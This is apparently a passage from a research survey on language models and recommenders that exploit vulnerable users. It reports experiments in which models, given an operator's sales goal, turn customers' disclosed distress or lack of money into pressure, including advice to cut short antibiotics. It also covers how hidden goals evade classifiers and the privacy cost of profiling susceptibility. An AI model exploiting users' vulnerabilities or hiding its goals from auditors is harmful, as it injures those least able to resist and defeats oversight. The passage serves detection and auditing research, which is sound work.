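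Each model gave two replies to each combination, or 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 80 replies per scenario. Of the 8,100 model-scenario pairs, 7,745 passed the initial check, giving 619,600 replies in total.

Two other language models judged whether each reply pushed the operator's goal and whether it exploited the customer's disclosure. A reply counted as exploiting the disclosure if at least one sentence used it as a reason or as pressure to take the option, decide at once or stop asking others. Sympathy and explanations of cost didn't count. The judges agreed less about exploitation than about pushing. But on replies where the two human annotators agreed, the judges' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time.

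The measure of targeting is a difference-in-differences:

τ = (e_goal,vulnerable − e_none,vulnerable) − (e_goal,control − e_none,control)

Here e is the share of replies that exploit the disclosed fact. The first bracket is how much the goal increases exploitation among customers who disclose a vulnerability, and the second is how much it increases exploitation among their matched controls. The controls are necessary because an assistant can also use "money is not an issue" as a reason to sell something. In an invented example, the goal raises exploitation from 4% to 26% for customers short of money and from 3% to 15% for the controls. The increases are 22 and 12 points, so τ is 10 points.

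In the nine open models, whose parameters are public, 13.9% of replies pushed the option, and a plainly stated goal raised that share to 54.1%. The table gives τ in percentage points.

| What the customer disclosed | Matched control | Open models, plain goal | Open models, points for success | Closed models, plain goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Calm | +6.7 | +11.6 | +8.7 |
| Very little money | Money not an issue | +10.4 | +15.8 | +9.0 |
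| Little knowledge of the subject | Some knowledge | −3.4 | −8.4 | −6.8 |
| Nobody to talk to | Family and friends to ask | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

For the open models with a plain goal, the 95% confidence intervals are 5.2 to 8.2 points for distress and 8.3 to 12.4 points for lack of money. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these two vulnerabilities more than its control. Averaging the four situations would give an effect of only 3.4 points, about a third of the effect for customers short of money. If those customers made up 2% of the total and nobody else were affected, their 10.4-point effect would raise the overall rate by 0.2 points.

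Which vulnerability a model exploited also depended on what it was promoting. When it promoted a costlier or faster option, distress increased exploitation by 14.5 points and lack of money increased it by 5.7. When it promoted skipping a protective step, distress increased exploitation by only 1.7 points and lack of money by 12.7. One Gemini model, offered points for success, told a waiter that the last six days of his antibiotics were mostly an expensive precaution and that he should save his money.

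Two models showed no significant positive targeting, for different reasons. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, so the study cannot show whether it would target vulnerable customers if it pursued such a goal. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the option in 31.3% of replies when the goal was plainly stated, but it exploited lack of money 6.7 points less than the control. When told to sell seat selection for $120, it advised a customer short of money not to pay for it on a 90-minute flight. GPT-4.1-mini, from an earlier generation, behaved like the open models, but newer models are not always safer. The newest Gemini model in the study had some of the largest effects, 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for lack of money.

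Unlike the model in the therapy simulation, which treated nearly all other users properly, these models often pushed the controls toward a worse option too, so the targeting is a difference of degree. The measure also counts only replies that use the disclosed fact, so it would miss an assistant that pushed distressed customers harder but argued only from the merits of the product. Because the customers were synthetic and sent one message each, the study does not show what real people would have done. It does show that many existing models can turn a one-sentence disclosure into pressure on request. Training on users' ratings would only need to reward a technique those models already have.

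### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

An auditor, such as a consumer-protection body reading complaints, can see a conversation but usually not the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small text classifiers to detect exploitation from the conversation alone. They trained the classifiers on data from the open models with a plain goal, then tested them on new scenarios, other instructions and the six closed models. The hardest task was deciding whether a reply that pushed an option also exploited the customer's disclosure. Half of the test replies did, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

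The best classifier was right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when it also had the customer's message. Language models not specifically trained for the task averaged at most 62%. Such models are convenient to use as filters, and their poor performance here is consistent with the trouble Williams and colleagues had with theirs.

Seeing the customer's message helps a classifier because the same reply can exploit one person and be harmless to another. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replaced the disclosed fact in each message with its opposite, kept the reply the same, and had the judges relabel it. For the 4,226 replies whose label changed, a classifier given only the reply could do no better than chance. When it was also given the message, it was right 96% of the time.

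Most of the errors involved replies to vulnerable customers. The best classifier missed 28.6% of the exploitative replies that open models wrote to people short of money, but 10.4% of those written to their controls. For closed models, it missed 30.4% and 3.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative replies may mention the customer's situation in similar words. They recommend a lower threshold for flagging replies to such customers, or human review.

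Classifiers also did worse on a kind of vulnerability missing from their training data. A classifier trained on three of the four situations and tested on the fourth had a 73% chance of scoring a randomly chosen exploitative reply above a randomly chosen non-exploitative one. The chance was 84% for a classifier trained on the same number of replies covering all four situations, and guessing would give 50%. This is a serious limitation if ordinary training can produce cues that nobody expected.

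A classifier's flags are also less reliable when harmful replies are rare. In a test where 9.1% of all replies were exploitative, one classifier found 67% of them, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. If only 0.2% of replies were exploitative and its error rates stayed the same, about one in 27 flagged replies would be exploitative. A reviewer would have to read many harmless conversations to find a few harmful ones, and the classifier would still miss a third of the harmful ones.

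Models sometimes push an option without being given a goal, so identifying whether a push came from an operator's goal is a separate task. Classifiers did this well when the operator had stated the goal openly. When the assistant had to hide the goal, the same performance measure fell to 61% for the open models and 53% for the unseen closed models, which is close to guessing. Two human annotators did little better, identifying the source correctly in 56% and 66% of such cases. Training on replies with both stated and hidden goals raised the figure for the closed models to 84%, so the replies contained usable evidence. Exploitation remained about as easy to detect when the goal was hidden.

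User complaints are also an incomplete safeguard, because people who approve of a harmful reply will not report it and others may not notice the manipulation. In interviews reported in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 young adults missed 64 of 374 manipulative replies, although each appeared beside a neutral alternative. Half of the participants missed excessive flattery.

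### Testing with paired profiles

A more direct test is to send the same request with two profiles, only one of which shows a sign of susceptibility, and compare how often the replies are harmful. The test conversations for Pedro were an early example, and Jiang and colleagues used the method on a large scale. Because the tester supplies the sign, the test does not depend on finding rare users by chance.

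Comparing profiles with and without a cue can take far fewer replies than sampling users at random. Suppose the cue raises the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 15.4%, an increase as large as the one for customers short of money. With the same statistical standard as before, a tester needs about 130 replies for each profile. If only 2% of users show the cue and the tester samples users at random, detecting the resulting change in the overall rate takes about 176,000 replies from each version of the model.

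Trivial changes in wording can also change a language model's replies, so a difference between two replies does not prove that the cue caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 919 medical questions. It changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence. They recommend comparing the edit of interest with harmless edits of about the same length. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

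Testers should also measure the direction of the change. Random changes go both ways and tend to cancel when a tester compares rates of harm, whereas a count of changed answers includes them all. The stricter comparison can still detect a real effect, since Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in another task, classifying people's occupations from their biographies. Using several wordings for each cue would further reduce the risk that one sentence explains the result.

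The choice of control profiles also matters. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of replies to people in distress, gives a model 16 versions of each post. Nine disclose a marginalised identity, four disclose a majority identity, two disclose only that the writer is a student or a teacher, and one discloses nothing. The student and teacher versions show how much the model reacts to any personal detail. A test for targeting could use the same design, with signs of dependence or distress in place of the marginalised identities.

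The judge should also be given the user's profile, because the same advice can be riskier for some people than for others. In a follow-up to the therapy experiment, the judge counted encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when it had information showing that the user was gullible. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model rated the advice about 5 out of 7 for safety without information about the user, but about 3 when told that the user was highly vulnerable. Including as many as five facts about the user in the request did not fully close the gap. The study is exploratory, and the researchers did not formally check the ratings against human judgments.

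So testers should report the rate of harm for each group, including the worst result, as well as the difference between profiles. An assistant that gives everyone the same risky investment advice shows no targeting in a paired test, but the advice may still ruin the people who can least afford a loss.

When a tester measures the rate of harm in many groups, the highest rate is usually an overestimate because the measurements are noisy. Suppose a tester examines 50 groups with 40 replies each, and the true rate of harm is 5% in every group. There is about an even chance that at least one group will show a rate of 15% or more. The tester should therefore collect new replies for the worst groups before concluding that the model treats them differently.

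A paired test can miss targeting if its profiles lack the relevant cue or if the cue appears only later in the conversation, as in the therapy conversations that began identically. Testing for late cues requires paired users who continue the conversation and react as real people of their type would. Current simulated users vary too little for testers to safely assume this for rare kinds of people.

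## Whether one person's preference dynamics can be learned without influencing that person

A realistic simulated user would have to respond to influence as the real person does, and so would a per-user model in an influence penalty. Building either one takes information about how that person responds. A simple argument suggests that collecting this information does some of the harm it is meant to prevent:

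1. Susceptibility is a response to influence.
2. Estimating a response requires variation in the influence.
3. Varying what a person sees influences that person.
4. Therefore, nobody can learn a person's susceptibility without influencing that person.

"Without influencing" could mean no influence, no added influence or bounded influence. With no influence, the person's preferences develop as they would have if the system had done nothing. With no added influence, the system may affect the person in ordinary use, but nobody changes what it shows in order to learn more about their preferences. With bounded influence, somebody changes what it shows, but keeps the resulting shift in preferences below a stated size and makes sure it fades.

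### Testing the premises

The first premise is true by definition, but a definition doesn't determine how to estimate the thing it defines. A doctor can warn a patient about a drug because the patient's relatives reacted badly to it. Similarly, a developer could predict someone's susceptibility from a trait that tends to go with it, though discovering that connection requires other people to have undergone the influence.

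The toy rule introduced earlier shows what is right about the second premise. Under that rule, content moves a person's liking by k times the distance between the content and the liking. If a recommender always shows content that exactly matches the person's current liking, that distance is zero and k has no effect, so an observer cannot estimate k from the record, however long it is. To learn k, the observer needs some content at a distance from what the person already likes. If liking also drifts for other reasons, the observer needs to compare times when the content differed.

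This variation can also come from outside the system. A friend may persuade someone to try betting, or an outage may keep a person off a platform for a week, and the system can record what happens next. The system adds no influence in these cases, but such events are rare, and their effects may not be comparable to those of a new policy. The friend may also have suggested betting because the person was already interested.

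The third premise leaves out how much the person changes and for how long. With the values of k used earlier, 0.05 and 0.5, the same content moves a susceptible person ten times as far as an ordinary one, so an experiment to identify susceptible people affects them the most. If b, the speed of return to the baseline, is 0.1 and the person sees no more such content, about half of the shift remains after seven steps, while if b is zero, the shift never fades.

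So the argument rules out measuring a susceptible person's own response without any influence, but not measuring it from influence that has already happened or keeping new influence small.

### What past data can supply

The 2022 estimation method uses records of earlier policies, so it adds no influence of its own. But those policies had already influenced the users in the records, and sometimes harmed them. If the records show that some users took up gambling after seeing advertisements for it, the knowledge used to protect later users comes from harm to these earlier ones.

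*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that estimates of users' preferences must account for the influence of recommendations on what they choose. Otherwise, a person who watches whatever comes first seems to have a strong taste for it.

Randomness in a platform's past choices can help if the platform recorded it. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes logs in which each entry holds the context, the action the system chose, the probability of that action, and its outcome, but not the outcomes of other actions. Because the system chose partly at random, an analyst can compare similar people who happened to see different things. The paper also cites a 2011 result that a platform can evaluate any policy without bias from its logs if it chooses actions uniformly at random for a random slice of its traffic.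 Setting up such a slice for this purpose would add an influence on the people in it, but analysing existing randomness does not.

Such comparisons estimate averages over many people and reveal little about any one of them. Suppose a past policy showed a gambling advertisement at 1% of steps, chosen at random. A person with a history of 1,000 steps has seen about ten. If the new policy would show ten in a row, that person's records almost certainly contain no example of such a run, since the probability of one starting at any given step is about 10⁻²⁰. A model can still predict the run's effect if it includes an assumption about how the effects of single exposures add up, but that assumption can't be tested with these records.

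Carroll and colleagues tested whether their 2022 model could predict preferences under random recommendations, a policy absent from its training data. The predictions resembled how the preferences of 1,000 simulated users actually changed. But the model received no user's history for this test, and the researchers compared distributions over the whole cohort. The test therefore shows that the model captured how the population's preferences drift, though a model could pass it and still be wrong about each person's response.

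Commercial pressure also tends to remove useful variation from the data. Lankireddy and colleagues found that recommenders that exploit more, mostly showing people what they are already expected to like, can polarise their users' preferences. Exploiting more also leaves little variation in the data, so the platforms that change people most may have poor data on how they did it.

Real logs are often incomplete as well. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analysed six months of ordinary use of a mobile news application, with 1,583 user profiles. The logs covered one layer of recommendations, not every article users might have seen elsewhere in the app. Users had to state their interests when they joined and could revise them later. Those revisions would have been direct evidence of changing preferences, but the available table held only each user's current profile, not a full history of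 revisions. Keeping that history would give later analysts a record of stated preferences over time without influencing users, though the platform would hold more personal data.

### What observation and intervention can reveal

No amount of past data can answer some questions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values lead to different distributions of data, so that enough data would reveal it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) examine in *From Observation to Intervention* when an observer can identify a bias in how a person perceives evidence. Such a bias differs from susceptibility, but both are hidden traits that affect behaviour only in combination with what happens to the person.

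In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed chance of success. The user learns from experience by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. An unbiased user perceives each outcome correctly. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes, and doesn't know the success rates.

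Biechy and colleagues first consider a static bias, in which a user perceives a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, regardless of what the user believes. (This u is a probability, not a preference.) An option with a true success rate μ then appears to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

In one of their simulations, u is 0.75, v is 0.15, and four options succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. To the biased user, they seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded at those rates would have the same experiences, and so make the same choices, with the same probabilities. No method that uses only choices can therefore tell the two users apart better than chance, as the theorem states. Several classifiers tested on histories of up to 800 choices were right 50.0% of the time, within 0.3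 percentage points.

The proof works only if the observer knows neither the outcomes nor the true rates. In the same simulations, an observer who saw the rewards could tell the users apart. The theorem therefore fits a betting platform poorly, because the platform knows which bets lost. It better fits an assistant that learns what a user did next but rarely how it turned out.

The result on intervention concerns users with confirmation bias, who always count an option's successes but count its failures less often as they grow more confident in it. Such a user can get stuck on a worse option. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, the biased user lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one by choosing worse options. To detect the bias, the observer makes the favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches to another option, while a biased user ignores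 them and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two with any desired accuracy.

In simulation, reaching 90% separation took 27 rounds when the observer made the option fail only if the user chose it freely, and 16 rounds when the observer both forced the user to keep choosing the option and made it fail. The first method was gentler, imposing 9.6 forced failures on the average unbiased user, compared with 16.1 for the second.

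| | Watching choices | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Static bias | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it if v = 0; not settled if v > 0 |
| Confirmation bias | Not settled | Reveals it if the user is confident enough |

The two main results are thus about different biases. Biechy and colleagues take them to suggest that robust alignment requires active intervention, but nobody has proved, for either bias, both that observation fails and that forced failures work. In the model where observation is proved to fail, forced failures can fail too, because when v is zero, both users perceive a forced failure as a failure and the observer learns nothing from it. Forced successes would distinguish the users in that model if u is below 1, because the biased user would miss some of them, but they would also reward people for choices that might be bad for them. An intervention has to act on the mechanism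 the observer wants to measure, so choosing one requires a good guess about that mechanism.

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend the procedure for real products. They write that 16 failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They have tested the dynamics only in simulation, and real choices also reflect habits, changing goals and attitudes to risk.

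### Borrowing from similar users

A developer who has little data on one person can combine it with data on everybody else. The usual method is shrinkage, which pulls each person's own average toward the population mean:

estimate = w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of responses observed from the person, σ is the standard deviation of a single response around that person's true value, and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across people. When responses are noisy or few, w is small and the estimate stays close to the population mean.

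In the earlier example, 98% of users shift by 0.01 and 2% by 0.8, which gives a mean of 0.0258 and a τ of about 0.11. If σ is 1 and n is 10, w is about 0.11. The expected estimate for a susceptible person is then

0.0258 + 0.11 × (0.8 − 0.0258) ≈ 0.11

or about a seventh of the true value. For an ordinary user the expected estimate is 0.024, which is off by only 0.014. Shrinkage reduces the average error over the whole population, but the outlier is the person it misjudges most. Raising w to 0.9 takes about 740 observations, each of them a response to influence.

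Shrinkage distorts the size of the estimates more than their order, so the system could still use them to decide whom to treat with caution. With the same numbers, and noise that follows a bell curve, about 96% of susceptible people would have an estimate above the limit of 0.05, but so would 22% of ordinary users. Among 1,000 people, the system would flag 19 of the 20 who are susceptible and about 220 who are not. An influence penalty based on the estimates would also treat a true shift of 0.8 as a shift of 0.11.

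The formula is also the wrong one for a population split into two distinct groups, because it works best when true values follow a bell curve. If the developer knew that 2% of people shift by 0.8 and everyone else by 0.01, 20 responses averaging 0.8 would put the probability that the person is susceptible at 91% and the estimate of their shift at 0.73. The developer therefore needs 740 responses because they don't know how susceptibility is distributed. As an earlier section explained, nobody knows this, and a developer who assumed two groups would make new mistakes if people formed a continuum.

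Comparing people with similar users, instead of with everyone, can reduce the error. Suppose 20% of the people in a group of similar users are susceptible. The group's mean shift is 0.168 and its τ is about 0.32, so with ten observations w rises to 0.5 and the expected estimate for a susceptible member rises to 0.48. This requires a measure of similarity that tracks susceptibility. Two people who like the same films need not be equally easy to influence, and questionnaires and profiles have so far predicted susceptibility only weakly.

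Some methods completely pool data across users. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026), for example, estimates a single preference function from the past choices of all users. This uses limited data well if people share the function, but it cannot represent someone who responds differently.

Data on how other people responded to influence can give a rough estimate of how a person's preferences would change, even if nobody has tried to influence that person. The estimate is least accurate for someone unlike the people in the data.

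### Recommending as both measuring and influencing

If other people's data cannot show how a person's preferences change, the system has to learn this from that person. This is difficult because a recommender learns a user's interests from responses to its suggestions, and the suggestions change those interests as it learns. *Learning Recommendations While Influencing Interests* (Meshram, Manjunath and Karamchandani, 2018) was an early paper to model this problem.

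Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a version simple enough to analyse exactly. A person's preferences are a vector p of length 1, and so is every item q. The person's liking for an item is the product p·q, which is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. After a recommendation, preferences change by

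p_{t+1} ∝ p_t + η_t (p_t·q_t) q_t

where the sign ∝ means that the result is rescaled to length 1. People move toward items that they like and away from items that they dislike, a tendency called biased assimilation. The step size η_t sets how far they move, so it plays the part of susceptibility.

The system learns about the person from the rating p_t·q_t, which also determines how the item changes the person's preferences. An item to which the person is indifferent gets a rating of zero and changes nothing. An item that matches the person's preferences exactly also changes nothing, but the system would already have to know those preferences to choose it. Almost any other item changes the person's preferences while giving the system information about them.

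Suppose an item lies 60° from someone's preferences, which gives a liking of 0.5. If η is fixed at 0.5, showing the item once reduces the angle to 49°, and showing it ten times reduces it to less than 2°. If η is fixed at 0.05, showing it ten times reduces the angle to 47°.

A recommender can therefore turn a person who mildly likes an item into an enthusiast for it by showing it repeatedly. Dean and Morgenstern measure failure by regret, the total shortfall from a perfect score of 1 at every step. This recommender's regret stays below a fixed amount however long it runs, about 1.3 in the example with η at 0.5. It gets this near-perfect score while learning almost nothing about what the person originally wanted.

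The paper therefore proposes a second goal, which scores each step by p_t·p_0, the agreement between the person's present and initial preferences. Under this goal, repeating a single item makes regret grow in proportion to time unless the item matches the initial preferences exactly. The better policy chooses at random among several items, with probabilities set so that their effects on the person's preferences balance around p_0.

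For example, suppose two items lie 30° to either side of the initial preferences p_0, and the system shows each half the time. The matrix Σ = E[qqᵀ] describes the average pull, which has strength cos² 30° = 0.75 along p_0 and sin² 30° = 0.25 perpendicular to it, so preferences that drift from p_0 tend to return. With items 60° to either side, the two strengths are swapped and preferences drift away permanently. The balance works only if the items are within 45° of the person's preferences. A catalogue that lacks suitable items on both sides cannot hold a person's preferences steady in this way.

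Dean and Morgenstern prove that with probability 1 − δ, regret over T steps is at most

4e²(s + 2)[1 + log((T + s)/s)] + T‖v − p_0‖

where v is the direction around which the pulls balance. If v equals p_0, the last term is zero and regret grows only logarithmically, so the average departure per step shrinks toward zero. If the designer is slightly wrong about the person's initial preferences, that term grows with every step.

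The other assumptions are strong, especially for susceptible people. The step size has to fall over time as η/(t + s), so each recommendation affects the person less than the one before. With a constant step size, preferences never settle, although they may stay close to p_0 if the steps are small. In the example with two items 30° away, the first recommendation moves the person by 9° with a constant η of 0.5, compared with 1.2° with an η of 0.05.

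The proof also requires a large s, so even the first steps must be small. For the same two items, 1,000 steps and a δ of 5%, the first step size can be at most about 0.004. Even that figure assumes that an unspecified constant in the theorem is 1; Dean and Morgenstern say only that it is below 175. They note that the requirements could be relaxed, or met by repeating one suitable item until the person becomes less responsive, but this would pull the person toward the item before the protection began. The policy may work better than the proof guarantees, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone who is very easy to influence and stays that way.

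The policy must also start from p_0, which the system has to learn from the person's ratings, even though the process of rating items changes their preferences. Dean and Morgenstern show that this is possible in principle. If the recommended items together cover every dimension of preference, nearby starting points lead to different sequences of ratings, so the system could work backwards from exact ratings to p_0. But the calculation uses the step sizes, so it assumes the system already knows how susceptible the person is.

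If ratings are exact, the system can also learn a person's susceptibility, η, by showing them an item just once more. Someone who rates an item 0.5 and then 0.655 on seeing it again has an η of 0.5, while someone whose second rating is 0.518 has an η of 0.05. In the first case, the system has found a highly susceptible person by moving their preferences by 11°. Real ratings are far from exact, and if five stars cover the range from −1 to 1, the two second ratings differ by only about a quarter of a star.

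Dean and Morgenstern left noisy ratings and unknown dynamics to later work. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, took up both problems for a different model. With symbols changed to match those above, it is

p_{t+1} = A p_t + B q_t + noise

y_t = q_tᵀ C p_t + noise

where y is the rating, A describes how preferences persist, and B describes how recommendations change them, so B carries the person's susceptibility. Sattar and colleagues show that a single person's history is enough to estimate the combined effect of past recommendations on present ratings, without data from anyone else. The error falls roughly with the square root of the length of the history.

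The history has to be long and varied. With d features per item and a memory of L steps, there are d²L numbers to estimate. Ten features and a memory of five steps give 500 numbers, so the person would have to rate well over 500 items. The square-root guarantee also requires that the items be chosen at random. A second guarantee holds for any sequence of items, so an analyst could use it to determine how much can be learned about one person from an existing record, without making new recommendations. Very little can be learned from a record that is too uniform. Both guarantees assume that the effects of a recommendation eventually fade, so they don't cover people whom one exposure changes permanently.

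*Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, a tutorial by Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026), describes a further complication. In standard linear control problems, an engineer can design the best estimator and the best controller separately and then combine them. This fails when the measurement depends on the product of state and input, as a rating depends on the product of preferences and item, because the item the system shows affects how much it can learn from the response. A system that tries to keep people's preferences steady will therefore sometimes have to choose between avoiding influence on them and learning whether it has influenced them.

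### Small probes

A cautious designer could probe a person's susceptibility by making small, temporary changes to what they see and measuring the response. Suppose the system asks for a rating from 0 to 1 before and after each probe, and each rating has a standard error of 0.1. A probe whose content differs from the person's liking by 0.8 would shift a susceptible user by 0.4, and two such probes would usually be enough to tell this person from an ordinary user. To keep the shift from each probe within 0.05, the difference can be at most 0.1, and the designer then needs about 77 probes.

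Halving the size of a probe quadruples the number required, so the total push doubles. Small probes are gentler only if each one's effect fades before the next probe. With b at 0.1, a shift takes about 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its size, so 77 probes spaced that far apart would take about 1,700 steps. By then the person's susceptibility may have changed.

The main weakness is that nobody can be sure in advance that a probe is reversible. Reversibility depends on b, which is part of what the designer is trying to learn, and one drink or one bet can have consequences that later content can't undo. Probing a harmless subject, such as taste in music, avoids this risk, but a person who readily follows advice on music may be hard to influence on gambling.

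Small probes may also mislead if a person's response isn't proportional to the size of the probe. Someone could resist mild encouragement completely but give way to persistent pressure. None of the theoretical work above validates small probes on real people, and Biechy and colleagues say this still has to be done with behavioural scientists.

### Volunteers and questionnaires

Consent lets participants decide whether to accept the influence, but doesn't reduce it. Researchers could ask adults to take part in repeated persuasion on low-stakes subjects, tell them afterwards what was done, and correct any false beliefs. Biechy and colleagues recommend settings of this kind, in which participants can check the evidence against a false belief for themselves.

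Studies that rely on volunteers are prone to selection bias. If 2% of people are highly susceptible, a study needs 5,000 volunteers to include 100 of them, and nearly 10,000 if such people are half as likely to volunteer. People in acute distress should mostly not take part, so the study would have especially little data on the people a chatbot could hurt most. Volunteers who expect an attempt at persuasion may also be more guarded than they are at home. Unless the person to be protected volunteers, the study supplies only the population part of the shrinkage formula.

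Questionnaires influence people much less, since they don't require persuading anyone. Their main weakness is validity. The scale that Jones and colleagues tested was only weakly related to whether an assistant changed people's answers. Asking also isn't always neutral, because a question about how tempting a drink would be might prompt a craving. Questionnaires may be more useful for tracking what people want over time than for asking how easily they change. Repeated answers, together with a log of what the system showed, would measure preferences more directly than clicks do.

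### Simulated users

A developer can try anything on a simulated person without harming anyone. But if a language model simulates Ana from her past messages, it has to fill in whatever they don't show about her response to influence with what it has learned about people in general. Simulation is therefore another way of estimating a person's susceptibility from similar users, and its errors are harder to see than those of a formula.

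Recent tests give mixed results even for ordinary people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), no language model could reproduce participants' initial stances. Unless the models were given the real stances, their belief changes differed significantly from people's. With the real stances, some models' final results no longer differed significantly, but the process still seemed different: the models could not predict which comments people would find most convincing, and they changed their views more often and in smaller steps. These smaller, more frequent steps suggest that the models may be poor at simulating a minority that makes large jumps.

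Simulators may work better if the simulated person's beliefs have more structure. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) gives the simulated person a network of related beliefs and updates them with Bayes' rule during a conversation. It checks whether the simulated person is easier to persuade in one direction than the other, and whether they give in to a persuader who merely repeats the claim. Either fault would make a simulator useless for measuring susceptibility. A language model judge rated the simulator's behaviour close to the human reference and above that of simpler simulators.

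The study also compared the simulator with changes in belief reported by 76 people. That is a reasonable start for testing typical behaviour. If 2% of people are highly susceptible, however, a group of 76 has about a one in five chance of containing none of them, and would probably contain at most two.

Some of the evidence also comes from language models, the kind of system under test. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) used them to simulate users and to label stances and reactions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated users with 451 real participants and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. A developer who relied on simulated users could overestimate how many people approve of a reply and miss those who object to it.

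### Which kind of learning is possible

If a system must not influence a person, its developer can learn how that person's preferences respond to influence only when something else has influenced them. Otherwise, the developer has to predict the person's response from other people's responses, and this prediction is likely to be badly wrong for an unusual person.

For ordinary content and long-standing users, a platform can realistically aim to learn how preferences change without adding any influence. It would have to record what people saw, how likely they were to see it, and how their stated preferences changed. The resulting model would describe responses to the kinds of influence the platform has already exerted, so it would be extrapolating when used in an influence penalty to evaluate new policies.

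Bounded influence can fill part of that gap where the stakes are low and the effects fade. But the designer has to choose the bound before knowing the person's susceptibility, k. A probe with a difference of 0.1 shifts the person by at most 0.05 if k is no higher than 0.5, but by 0.09 if k is 0.9. A sensible designer would therefore start, as early drug trials do, with a probe that should be safe for the most susceptible person imaginable, and increase it slowly.

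For the most serious harms, even a small test of a person's susceptibility may be unsafe. For example, a developer cannot have an assistant encourage a former drinker to drink a little to find out whether that person would give in. The system has to act on a guess based on other people or on signs of vulnerability, or else avoid the encouragement with everyone.

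## What modelling each person's susceptibility costs in privacy

A developer who managed to estimate each person's susceptibility would know which users need extra caution, but anyone else who obtained the estimates would know whom to exploit. Suppose a system flags some users as probably susceptible, and let q be the share of flagged users who really are. Extra caution, such as leaving out a gambling advertisement, spares each susceptible user a harm B and costs each of the others a small inconvenience c. It is worthwhile if

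qB > (1 − q)c

As with any other cue, the gains from exploiting flagged users outweigh the losses once q is high enough. A more accurate flag raises q, so it helps both the safeguard and the exploiter.

The threshold for caution can still differ from the threshold for exploitation. If the harm is 20 times as bad as the inconvenience, caution is worthwhile once q exceeds about 5%. In the earlier shrinkage example, a crude estimate flagged 19 of the 20 susceptible people in a thousand along with about 220 others, so q was 8%. That justifies caution, but an optimiser whose gains and losses are equal would gain nothing from exploiting the flagged group unless q were above 50%. A fraudster loses almost nothing when someone ignores a message, so 8% is enough to make exploitation worthwhile. A crude estimate can therefore be safe to give to some systems but dangerous if a fraudster obtains it.

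A system that learns from ratings can learn to misuse the estimate if it is among the inputs, even if no one intends this. Businesses that deploy an assistant can also instruct it to exploit a known weakness, as Jiang and colleagues' experiments showed. Hiding the estimate from the model that writes the replies prevents direct use, but the safeguard's behaviour can still reveal it. If a platform never shows gambling advertisements to flagged users, someone who compares what different people see can guess who is flagged.

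### Collecting, inferring and keeping

Modelling susceptibility reduces privacy in three ways. First, it requires intimate data. To estimate how a former drinker responds to influence, a platform needs a record of what he saw, what he did next and how his stated wishes changed, which together reveal what tempts him.

Modelling a person's susceptibility can also mean inferring things he never disclosed. A model might infer from his late-night messages that he has relapsed, which would expose something he wanted to keep private. If the inference is wrong, the system may treat him as though he had relapsed.

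The third privacy risk comes from keeping a record of how he can be influenced. A stranger who read that he usually gives in after repeated reassurance would know how to sway him. Deleting the diary doesn't remove this risk if the platform keeps the record, and he can't change how he responds to pressure as easily as he can change a stolen password.

### What language models infer from ordinary traces

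Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested how much a language model can learn about pseudonymous users from their public posts. They collected an average of 857 posts and comments from each of 250 active Reddit users. Their system inferred about 86 attributes per user, and 56% of all attributes were sensitive details, such as health conditions and family matters, that would not easily identify the person. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every high-confidence inference. But they did not know the truth about these users, so they could judge only whether the posts supported the inferences.

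A second test used 220 Twitter accounts belonging to public figures, academics and doctoral students, whose details could be checked elsewhere. Even after software masked names, places and numbers in the tweets, 82% to 91% of the attributes the models inferred were correct, depending on the model and the group. A separate copy of GPT-4 graded the inferences about public figures using information the model already held, so those results are less reliable. Profiling one person with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a human needed roughly an hour.

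People who post nothing on social media still leave traces in the advertisements they are shown. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tried to infer people's attributes from their Facebook advertisements using a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A browser plugin recorded 435,314 advertisements shown to 891 Australian volunteers, who also answered a questionnaire about themselves. The model described the advertisements, summarised each browsing session and guessed the person's attributes from the summaries. The table compares the model's accuracy, when it was told that the users were Australian, with that of random guesses weighted by national statistics.

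| Attribute | Language model | Random guesses from national statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76.4% | 49.9% |
| Employment | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Education | 44.4% | 26.6% |
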